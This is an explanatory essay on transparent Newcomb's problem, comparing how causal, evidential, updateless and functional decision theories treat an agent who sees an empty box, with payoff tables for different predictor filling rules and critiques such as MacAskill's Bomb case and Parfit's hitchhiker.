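# Transparent Newcomb with an Empty Box: Should You Leave the Thousand Dollars Behind?

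## What is transparent Newcomb, and why would anyone refuse money they can see?

Transparent Newcomb is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. An agent is offered two see-through boxes. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A very reliable predictor decided which by forecasting the agent's behaviour, and has since left. The agent can take both boxes (two-box) or only box B (one-box). Suppose she sees that box B is empty. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. In some versions of the problem, an agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) will still one-box. The reasons for this recommendation, the empty-box verdict, come from an older puzzle and from a view about the standpoint from which an agent should judge her choices.

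### From the closed box to the open one

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In that version box B is opaque, so the agent chooses without knowing what it contains. The predictor put the million there if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. Nozick asked readers to imagine being almost certain that the prediction was right. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the predictor's accuracy at 99% in *Functional Decision Theory*.

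The two standard theories of rational choice disagree here. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should take the act with the best expected effects, and nothing she does now can affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. If p is her probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she should two-box. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should take the act that would be the best news, given what she already knows. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that B is full, for an expected $990,000, whereas learning that she had two-boxed would leave a 1% chance of the million, for an expected $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing.

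In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher made box B transparent as well. The predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing B full. Scientific American (1974) had already published an intermediate case, in which box B is transparent only on its far side and someone else has been looking into it for a week. An EDT agent has no reason to change her decision in that case, since she has learned nothing herself, but she does change it once she can see inside.

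If an EDT agent sees the million, one-boxing can no longer be good news about whether it is there. Two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If she learned that she was about to two-box, she would conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, because she can see the money. If box B is empty, two-boxing gets her $1,000 and one-boxing gets her nothing. The CDT agent makes the same comparisons and reaches the same answers. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, works through the empty case and finds no reason to hesitate. So followers of both theories two-box whatever they see. A competent predictor knows this and almost never fills the box for them, so they almost always leave with $1,000. According to Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, the variant matters because EDT had seemed to suit people who think a rational agent should end up rich, yet here its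 followers do no better than CDT's.

### Judging a policy before looking

In an updateless theory, the agent evaluates her options from the standpoint she held before she saw anything. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. The algorithm should work out what follows from returning one output rather than another on that input, everywhere that something runs or predicts it.

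Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle with much the same structure as the empty box. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent knows it. Paying now gains the agent nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. Before the toss, though, assuming an accurate predictor, being someone who pays was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while being someone who refuses was worth nothing. The UDT agent pays even though she knows the coin landed heads, because she is following the plan with the best average result over both ways it could have landed.

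The general rule in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* is to follow the policy that looks best by one's prior beliefs. A policy specifies what the agent does for each thing she might see. Its prior expected value is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities she held before looking. Transparent Newcomb allows four policies. The labels "conformist" and "rebel" come from *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

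| Policy | Payoff if B is full | Payoff if B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist: one-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel: two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Within either column, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, and that is all a CDT or EDT agent needs to know once she has looked. Before she looks, she also has to ask which column she is likely to end up in, and that varies with the policy, because the predictor fills the box according to what she foresees. The prior expected value of a policy is therefore:

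(chance that B is full, given the policy × payoff if full) + (chance that B is empty, given the policy × payoff if empty)

On this measure, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind when the other box is empty costs very little if the people who follow it hardly ever see an empty box. If the box gets filled because they are willing to leave the money, the policy earns them many times what it costs.

Dai's 2009 version of UDT picked the best output for whichever input had arrived, rather than ranking whole policies. In 2010, Dai found that an agent who reasons this way can fail to coordinate with herself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless her choice matches the one she would have made had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have chosen $10 in that case, she chooses $10 now. An agent who chooses a single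 policy covering both outcomes always gets the $20. Later statements of UDT have used the policy version.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach similar results by another route. In their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts it. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, and it would be odd to imagine the first giving a different answer while the second stayed the same. Likewise, an FDT agent in the original Newcomb's problem does not imagine two-boxing while holding the prediction fixed. She imagines that if she two-boxed, the box would probably be empty, so she one-boxes, without believing that her choice sends any signal back in time.

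In the transparent version, CDT and FDT agents treat what they see differently. A CDT agent who sees a full box conditions on it, so she discards every possibility in which the box is empty and chooses among what remains. An FDT agent's model of the world has one variable for the output of her decision function when the input is a full box and another for its output when the input is an empty box. Instead of conditioning on what she sees, she uses it to identify which variable she is now setting. When she sees the million, she asks what would follow if her function returned "two-box" on a full box. The predictor would very likely have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the expected payoff is $11,000, against roughly $990,000 if the function returns "one-box". She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind. Schwarz finds this reasoning "insane" because the agent can see the million, so what the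 box would have contained under some other supposition is irrelevant.

FDT leaves unsolved the problem of saying what else would be different if a mathematical function had a different output, which is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares take the relevant dependencies as given, and describe working them out from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Schwarz doubts that it has a solution, because in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. UDT needs the same kind of account whenever it is unclear what a predictor would have concluded, but in a problem with a stated accuracy and a short list of policies, the averages can be calculated without one. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that their preferred formal version of FDT also ranges over policies, though this makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

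### Updateless agents still use evidence

"Updateless" can sound like "ignores what she sees", and MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises an objection along these lines. He is answering Abram Demski, then a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, who had suggested that FDT does best when we measure expected utility by the agent's prior. MacAskill imagines choosing between an avocado and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and has evidence that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado is the best choice by his prior, yet he should obviously eat the hummus.

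Demski replied beneath MacAskill's post that the policy with the highest expected value by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. If the prior gives a 70% chance that one prefers avocado, always eating avocado yields the better sandwich 70% of the time, while eating whichever one turns out to like yields it every time. The second policy therefore has the higher expected value by the prior, and under it someone who discovers that she likes hummus eats hummus. Demski is right, and the objection fails against any theory that ranks policies. Dai's original post contains a similar case with an urn of five red and five white balls, where the algorithm must give the probability of red before each draw. The best plan is to answer with the share of red balls among those remaining, exactly as someone who updated after each draw would.

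In the sandwich case, the chance of discovering a taste for hummus does not depend on what one would eat after discovering it. The policy therefore splits into separate choices, one for each possible discovery, and the best choice in each case is the one the agent would make after updating. The two ways of reasoning can lead to different choices when an agent's planned response to an observation affects how likely she is to make that observation, or what she receives in some other situation. A predictor who reads the agent's plans before filling a box creates this kind of dependence.

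### Why leave $1,000 beside a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing on a full box, which also apply when the box is empty. First, CDT and EDT agents who knew about the problem in advance would bind themselves to one-box, and if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to act as though you had. Second, EDT agents would pay for a blindfold because they know that seeing inside the box will cost them the million, but a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Third, one-boxers get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares think this last argument, from utility achieved, is what makes the other two persuasive.

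Schwarz answers that it depends on whom one compares. Among people who see a full box, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who see an empty one. One-boxers do better overall only because they are more likely to face a full box. The two sides disagree about whether that advantage should affect the choice once the box is in view, and counting winnings cannot settle that question. A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, treats the extra consideration in favor of one-boxing as something like cooperation with one's past self. This moves the dispute outside decision theory proper without changing the recommendations.

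Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from a comparison with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe, paying gains her nothing, yet many people think she should pay. The rescue corresponds to the million and the fare to box A, so paying corresponds to one-boxing on a full box. The comparison is good, but it lends much less support to one-boxing on an empty box, because the counterpart there would be a hitchhiker who throws away $1,000 even though the driver has left her behind.

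Whether an updateless agent ever leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box depends on the filling rule, which specifies what the predictor must expect her to do before it puts the million in box B. Drescher's predictor, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, considers only what the agent would do on seeing B full. Under that rule, refusing the $1,000 when B is empty doesn't help anyone get the million, so an FDT agent who finds B empty takes both boxes like anyone else. She would leave the $1,000 only if the rule took into account what she would do on seeing B empty.

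## When does updateless reasoning say to one-box on an empty box?

Whether updateless reasoning says to one-box on an empty box depends on the rule the predictor uses to fill box B. Because the boxes are transparent, the agent can plan one response to seeing B full and another to seeing it empty, and the predictor can consider either response or both. Under the full-box rule, she puts the million in B if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. Under the empty-box rule, she does so if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it empty. Under the both-cases rule, she does so only if she expects the agent to one-box in both situations.

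### The value of each policy

Suppose the predictor applies her rule correctly 99% of the time and does the reverse in the other 1%, so that a mistake either leaves B empty when she should have filled it or fills it when she should have left it empty. Drescher considered this arrangement for the full-box rule, and argued that an agent who sees the million should still leave the $1,000 behind. The prior expected values of the four policies are:

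| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box only if full (conformist) | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| One-box only if empty (rebel) | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |

Under the full-box rule, the predictor expects the conformist to one-box on a full box, so there is a 99% chance that B is full and she leaves with $1,000,000. This contributes $990,000 to her expected payoff. There is a 1% chance that the predictor errs and B is empty, in which case she takes both boxes for $1,000. This adds $10, for a total of $990,010.

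The first two rows are the same in every column because an agent who acts the same way whatever she sees satisfies either all three rules or none of them. The rules differ only in how the predictor treats conformists and rebels.

### The full-box rule: take the $1,000

Under the full-box rule, the conformist policy is the best of the four, and an agent following it two-boxes when B is empty. Its expected payoff is $10 higher than that of always one-boxing, which is the $1,000 in box A multiplied by the 1% chance of finding B empty. If the predictor never erred, the two policies would tie at $1,000,000, because an agent following either would never find B empty.

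Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same answer in passing. They want to know what an FDT agent should do on seeing a full box, and for that they need to allow for what she would do if the box were empty. Yudkowsky and Soares write q for her prior probability of two-boxing on an empty box. The two options on a full box then have these expected values:

- one-box: $990,000 + q × $10
- two-box: $10,010 + q × $990

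One-boxing does far better whatever q is, so they can leave q open. They note in parentheses that the correct value of q is 1 and invite the reader to verify this.

Under the full-box rule, the prediction depends on the FDT agent's output for a full box, so what she does on seeing B empty doesn't affect how likely it is to be empty. Two-boxing gets her $1,000 more whenever B is empty, so she two-boxes, and q is 1. Substituting q = 1 and then q = 0 into the two formulas gives the four figures in the full-box column.

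MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) reach the same conclusion about this version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They calculate that an agent who commits in advance to one-boxing when the box is full can expect $990,010, and they note that she is free to take the $1,000 if it is empty. A critic who wants an example of FDT turning down $1,000 beside an empty box therefore needs a different predictor.

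### The other two rules: leave it

Under the empty-box rule, the rebel policy has the highest expected payoff, at $990,990. The rebel takes both boxes when B is full and leaves with nothing when B is empty. This policy does best because the predictor rewards only a willingness to leave box A behind when B is empty, and an agent with that willingness will seldom find B empty. The predictor doesn't reward leaving box A behind when B is full, so the updateless agent takes both boxes in that case, as a CDT agent would. This earns her $990 more on average than always one-boxing.

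Always one-boxing is the best policy under the both-cases rule, and the next-best, always two-boxing, is worth only $11,000. An agent who means to one-box in both situations might be tempted to make an exception for an empty box. If the chance of an empty box stayed at 1%, the exception would add $10 to the value of her policy. But the predictor would very probably foresee the exception, so the chance that B is full would drop from 99% to 1%, and the value of her policy would fall by $979,010.

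So an updateless agent one-boxes on an empty box under both of these rules. In the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, she sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

Always one-boxing can be the better policy even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. Let e be her error rate under the both-cases rule. Always one-boxing is then worth (1 − e) × $1,000,000, and always two-boxing, which remains the best alternative, is worth $1,000 + e × $1,000,000. The two are equal when e is 49.95%, and one-boxing is worth more when e is lower. At an error rate of 49%, always one-boxing is worth $510,000 and always two-boxing $491,000. An agent who always one-boxes against this predictor finds the box empty 49% of the time and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

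### Why the predictor can't simply forecast the choice

With transparent boxes, the predictor's rule needs the conditions because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts and can respond to it. In the original puzzle, she has the same information whatever the predictor did, so the predictor can simply fill B if she will in fact one-box.

If the predictor fills B, the rebel takes both boxes, so the predictor should have left it empty. If the predictor leaves B empty, the rebel takes only B, so the predictor should have filled it. As Arbital points out, no predictor, however skilled, could follow the unconditional rule for every possible agent. MacDermott and colleagues trace the rule to versions of the problem by the philosophers David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius, and add that the trouble doesn't depend on any view about causation. Even the statistical claim that B is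 full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes, and empty in 99% of those where she two-boxes, is false of a rebel.

Conformists cause the opposite problem. A conformist one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if it is empty, so the predictor is right whether she fills B or leaves it empty, and the unconditional rule doesn't determine whether the conformist gets the million. The predictor could break the tie by considering the two cases in a fixed order. If she imagines B full first, and considers the empty box only if the agent wouldn't one-box on seeing B full, conformists get the million. If she starts with the empty box, they get $1,000.

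One solution is to forbid the policies that cause the problem, as Christopher Meacham did in a 2010 article. This keeps the predictor accurate, but it also removes a policy we might want to evaluate, which under the empty-box rule would be the best one.

MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's policy rather than on her act. They represent decision problems as graphs, with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. If the prediction depends on the act, and the agent sees the prediction before acting, the arrows form a loop. If the prediction depends on the policy, one arrow runs from the policy to the prediction and another from the prediction to the act, so there is no loop. All three filling rules avoid the loop because each is a condition on the agent's policy.

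Drescher gave much the same answer when a commenter in an online discussion raised the case of the rebel. The predictor in *Good and Real* simulates the agent on the tentative assumption that B contains the million, and fills B if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. A rebel two-boxes in that simulation, so she finds B empty and then one-boxes. There is no contradiction, because the predictor did not have to forecast what the rebel would do on seeing B empty.

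Suppose an agent who would have one-boxed on a full box finds B empty and takes both boxes. By Drescher's definition, the predictor was wrong even though the agent two-boxed, because the predictor misjudged what the agent would have done with a full box. Nobody can observe this error directly when B is empty. In Arbital's version of the problem, everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed, while some of those who found an empty box have been indignant. Arbital comments that the indignant ones are probably wrong about what they would have done, given the predictor's record in the cases anyone can test.

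Drescher added that a single simulation is not essential, and the book includes a variant with two. If the predictor simulates the agent once with a full box and once with an empty one, she can get four pairs of results, one for each policy, and the problem is well defined as long as its author says what she does with each pair. The both-cases rule is the version in which she fills B for only one of the four. (Whether an agent who sees an empty box might herself be one of the simulations is a separate matter.)

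### Choosing a policy, or one output at a time

The table ranks whole policies, whereas Dai's 2009 version of UDT picked one output at a time. The two methods give the same answer under the full-box and empty-box rules, because the better response to each observation doesn't depend on what she would do after the other. They can give different answers under the both-cases rule.

Suppose the agent sees an empty box and considers only her response to it. If she expects she would one-box on a full box, then by her prior, one-boxing now is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $10,990, so she should one-box. If she expects she would two-box on a full box, she fails the predictor's condition whether or not she leaves the $1,000. One-boxing is then worth $10,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so she should two-box.

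Her best response to a full box also depends on what she expects to do on an empty one. If she expects to one-box on an empty box, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $10,010. If she expects to two-box on an empty box, one-boxing on a full box is worth $10,990 and two-boxing $11,000. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are therefore both self-consistent, since an agent who expects to follow either policy would do worse by changing just one response. This holds even though always one-boxing is worth ninety times as much as always two-boxing.

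*UDT1.01*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the general problem as a game among versions of an agent who receive different observations. They all want the same thing, but each chooses as if the others' moves were fixed. They can end up in an equilibrium where no version gains by changing her move alone, even though all of them would do better if they changed together. An agent can make that joint change by choosing a policy, which sets every version's move at once.

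McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the policy version as a calculation that the agent completes before using any observation. For each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, she computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes E, M(f, E) is the weight she gives to E if she implements f, and U(E) is how much she values it. She finds the mapping with the highest total, and when an input arrives she returns whatever that mapping assigns to it. Under the both-cases rule the highest total is $990,000, for always one-boxing, and it makes no difference what she would otherwise have expected of herself.

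Both parts of this procedure matter. MacDermott and colleagues point out that selecting a policy won't have the desired effect if the agent still conditions on her observation. If she takes it as given that B is empty before comparing the four policies, the two that two-box on seeing it empty pay $1,000 and the other two pay nothing.

An agent who chooses one output at a time would settle on the worse policy only if she were nearly certain that she two-boxes. When she sees an empty box, one-boxing has the higher prior expected value as long as she thinks there is at least about a 0.1% chance that she would one-box on a full box. When she sees a full box, a chance of about 0.001% that she would one-box on an empty one is enough. But a capable reasoner may well be this sure about her own behaviour, and then the calculation favours two-boxing.

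This matters for FDT because the formula Yudkowsky and Soares print chooses a single output for the observation at hand. MacDermott and colleagues also notice this, and for simplicity they treat FDT as choosing the whole policy. In their footnote on policies, Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas. They are right that it doesn't matter in their own version of transparent Newcomb, which uses the full-box rule. But under the both-cases rule it matters with just one agent and one predictor, unless the predictor counts as a second agent. An FDT agent who applies the printed formula under that rule, and is certain that she would two-box on a full box, will take the $1,000 beside an empty one. She will leave it in the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, where she chooses a policy.

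## Does choosing a certain loss refute the theory?

A critic can turn the empty-box verdict into a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a view is false because something absurd follows from it:

1. An agent who is certain of her situation, and of what each act would pay her, should take the act that pays most.
2. An agent who sees that box B is empty is certain that two-boxing would pay $1,000 and one-boxing nothing.
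3. Under the empty-box and both-cases rules, UDT recommends that she one-box.
4. Therefore UDT is false.

The prior expected values of the policies determine what UDT recommends. A defender of UDT therefore has to deny either that the agent is certain of the payoffs or that her certainty settles what she should do.

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls the opening premise Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy it. He argues that an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need to work out expected utilities and can just compare the outcomes. He anticipates the objection that a good reasoner never gives an empirical claim probability 1. He answers that an agent does give probability 1 to her evidence, and that one could write a very similar principle for agents who are almost certain. A little doubt wouldn't help the case for taking only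 the empty box anyway, because two-boxing still gets the agent $1,000 more if she has misread the box and it does hold the million.

A defender of FDT might deny that one-boxing would get the agent nothing. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as sometimes claiming that an agent who took the empty box would find a million in it. He objects that this is false in ordinary English, because the box is a normal one that is already empty, and anyone who took it would get an empty box. He advises them to speak only of what would be the case if FDT recommended one-boxing. (His example doesn't fit the full-box rule they adopt, under which FDT recommends taking both boxes when B is empty.) A defender who follows this advice accepts that one-boxing gets the agent nothing, and has to reject Guaranteed Payoffs instead.

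### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill argues from a different case, Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

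CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that whether Bomb matches the empty-box problem depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would take Left, which is free. A real agent who finds a bomb there can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the predictor leaves the bomb out only for people who would take Left despite seeing a bomb there, and the case has the same structure as the empty-box rule.

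| | Transparent Newcomb, empty-box rule | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Box B is empty | Left contains a bomb |
| What would have earned the reward | Willingness to one-box on seeing this | Willingness to take Left on seeing this |
| The reward | $1,000,000 in box B | No bomb, so she saves $100 |
| Cost of going through with it now | $1,000 | A slow death |
| Predictor's error rate | 1% | 1 in 10²⁴ |

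The reward in Bomb is tiny and the cost enormous, so UDT recommends Left only because the predictor almost never errs. Let e be the error rate, and let L be the loss in dollars that the agent would count as equally bad as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb, she meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, and the policy costs e × L on average. If her policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, she pays $100 except when the predictor errs and leaves Left empty, for an average cost of (1 − e) × $100. UDT recommends Left when

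e × L < (1 − e) × $100

With e at 10⁻²⁴, this holds if L is less than about $10²⁶, which is nearly a trillion years of current world economic output. That figure can mislead if it is read as what she would pay to escape certain death. The question is whether she would pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death. Hardly anyone would, so MacAskill is right about what the theory recommends to people with ordinary preferences. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the threshold falls to $9,900, and an updateless agent who values her life at more than that takes Right.

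Bomb makes the reductio more vivid without changing its logic. Supporters of FDT also couldn't disown this kind of recommendation by pointing to their choice of the full-box rule, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept one like it elsewhere. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the agent wires her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. The agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will save $1,000 but lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

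### Would the principle also forbid paying the driver?

Defenders answer that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out too much. Under this principle, Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she is safe in the city. Many people think she should pay the driver, so the principle is much less obvious than it looked.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker case "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing on a full box. They suggest that someone might pay the driver but take both boxes because the money is vivid in the box story, while death in the desert is vivid in the hitchhiker story. Another explanation they offer is that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones, since refusing to pay would betray someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

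The moral overtones may undermine the argument that relies on them. In these problems, dollars stand for everything the agent cares about. If she would hate to cheat her rescuer, keeping the fare doesn't really leave her $1,000 better off, and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't require her to keep it. Replying to a reader in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz similarly argues that real people care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing, so the case for FDT may depend on simplistic assumptions about what they want.

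One way to test this is to remove the person the agent owes something to. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. He woke you thirty years ago, and you must now decide whether to do it. In a case from Schwarz, having children would make the agent miserable, but her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

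In both cases the agent, like the hitchhiker, already has the benefit, and no sacrifice now can make it more secure. A reader who would pay the driver but keep the leg may be paying because they owe the driver. The test is imperfect, though, because most people value a leg far more than $1,000, and a father who once faced the same choice is not quite a predictor.

Even if paying the driver is rational, and for FDT's reasons, that gives only limited support to the empty-box verdict. The hitchhiker is alive because she was willing to pay, and the agent with a full box has her million because she was willing to leave the $1,000. Each can regard the money as the price of something she got. The agent with an empty box was willing too, but the predictor failed to detect it, so she has received nothing for her willingness and never will. She is like a hitchhiker who throws away $1,000 after the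 driver has left her behind.

One could therefore hold that an agent should stick to a plan only if she is better off for having had it. On this view, she pays the driver and one-boxes on a full box under the full-box rule, but takes the $1,000 beside an empty box and takes Right in Bomb. This fits many people's reactions, but it costs her about $980,000 on average under the empty-box and both-cases rules, so someone who holds this view can no longer argue that the rational agent is the one who ends up rich. A defender of UDT can add that the distinction between plans that have benefited her and plans that haven't looks arbitrary, because an agent who cares only about what she will get from now on has no reason to care whether she was rescued in the past.

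But an agent like that can also refuse in both cases. The hitchhiker case gives a reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box only to people who would pay the driver for FDT's reasons. In Schwarz's blackmail example, the agent can escape ruin by paying $1 and will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the agent should obviously pay, but he grants that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

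In a reply to the sandwich objection beneath the same essay, Abram Demski traces the disagreement to what counts as the decision problem. He proposes that anyone who states a problem should clearly specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they deal with the whole arrangement. Bomb includes a predictor with a stated error rate, so other outcomes were possible, and Demski counts those too. For MacAskill, the problem begins when the agent reads the note, and whatever might have happened before then is irrelevant. Guaranteed Payoffs is compelling if MacAskill is right about where the problem begins, but an updateless theorist denies that it begins there.

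### A good disposition and a bad act

Critics can reject the empty-box verdict and still explain why it attracts people. MacAskill proposes global CDT, which judges dispositions, rules and characters, as well as acts, each by its own effects. Under the empty-box rule, if you had been disposed before the prediction to leave the $1,000, that would very probably have caused the predictor to fill box B, so the disposition is a good one to have. But leaving the $1,000 once the box is empty has no good effects, so it is the wrong act.

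MacAskill rejects the label "rational irrationality" for this because he isn't calling one thing both rational and irrational. He draws a comparison with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Someone who keeps promises and stands by friends without calculating may do more good than someone who calculates every time, even though keeping some of those promises is wrong by the utilitarian standard.

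Schwarz uses a similar distinction against the argument from precommitment. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who knew of Newcomb's problem in advance would bind herself to one-box, which means turning her future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan. When the time came she would one-box, but she wouldn't be deciding anything, so her behaviour is no evidence that one-boxing is a rational decision. An updateless agent, however, deliberates in front of the empty box, compares the policies and concludes that she should leave the $1,000. The critics object to that conclusion.

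The general question is whether it can be rational to be resolute, which means sticking to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that it can. According to some of these arguments, an act is rational if it follows from a beneficial way of deliberating. Under global CDT, such an act can still be irrational.

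Demski replies to MacAskill that keeping the levels apart makes the difficulty clearer but doesn't remove it. If they could choose a procedure for later problems, followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT, while followers of FDT would keep theirs. An agent who accepts global CDT should want to become someone who ignores its advice about acts. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, although they note that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's choices may be inconsistent over time.

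It isn't clear that a true theory of rational acts has to pass this test. MacAskill points out that learning utilitarianism is true could make someone a worse utilitarian, and this wouldn't show that utilitarianism is false. FDT also fails the test in some possible worlds. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, an FDT agent would have good reason to wish she followed a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma, and they concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

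Schwarz illustrates this weakness with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if and only if it works out that the agent would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes this time, so committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this case less fair than the original.

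The case is a good reply to the claim that one-boxers always do better. It is a weaker objection to UDT, because an updateless agent whose prior covered both problems would weigh them by their probability, and would plan to two-box in the original if she thought the revenge version likely enough. However, her expected advantage is calculated from her own prior, and the critics deny that this prior should guide her choice once she can see the box.

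### Keeping faith with a past self

This disagreement has changed little since Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors, who had already been through one round, rejected it. Schwarz attributes the rejection mainly to the presentation, and says that finding a paper unconvincing is no reason to reject it. FDT reached a leading journal two years later in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued for it with new cases. They claim that in one of these cases the best act is causally dominated, meaning that another act does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. They were therefore already rejecting a principle close to Guaranteed Payoffs.

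By June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog knew of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, having first counted Levinstein and then corrected the essay. The count reflects the theory's reception but adds no argument. The essay more usefully challenges FDT's supporters to explain why a disposition that is good to have should make the resulting acts rational. Supporters had told the blogger that burning to death in Bomb benefits the agent, because she is better off if her algorithm is disposed to do it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that when she chooses, she knows the act will bring her nothing.

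Nine days after that essay, a LessWrong post proposed still recommending such acts but no longer claiming that they are rational in the decision theorist's sense. Under this proposal, an agent commits once to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she later finds a bomb in Left or nothing in box B, she can agree with the critics that keeping her commitment is irrational, but keep it out of loyalty to her past self. The introduction to the post's series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, presents "commitment theory" as a mundane and uncontroversial place to start.

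This proposal concedes the critics' point about the rationality of the act. MacAskill already held that the disposition is worth having but the act is irrational, and Schwarz held that a rational agent might bind herself. The proposal adds a reason to go through with the act, but that reason looks weak when the box is empty. The past self wanted the million, the plan for getting it has failed, and nobody gains if the agent keeps to it. Someone who has received a promise can usually release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. A defender may reply that if she were ready to release herself, the predictor would have noticed and left the box empty. That explains why she needed a firm commitment beforehand, but it doesn't give her a reason to honour it now.

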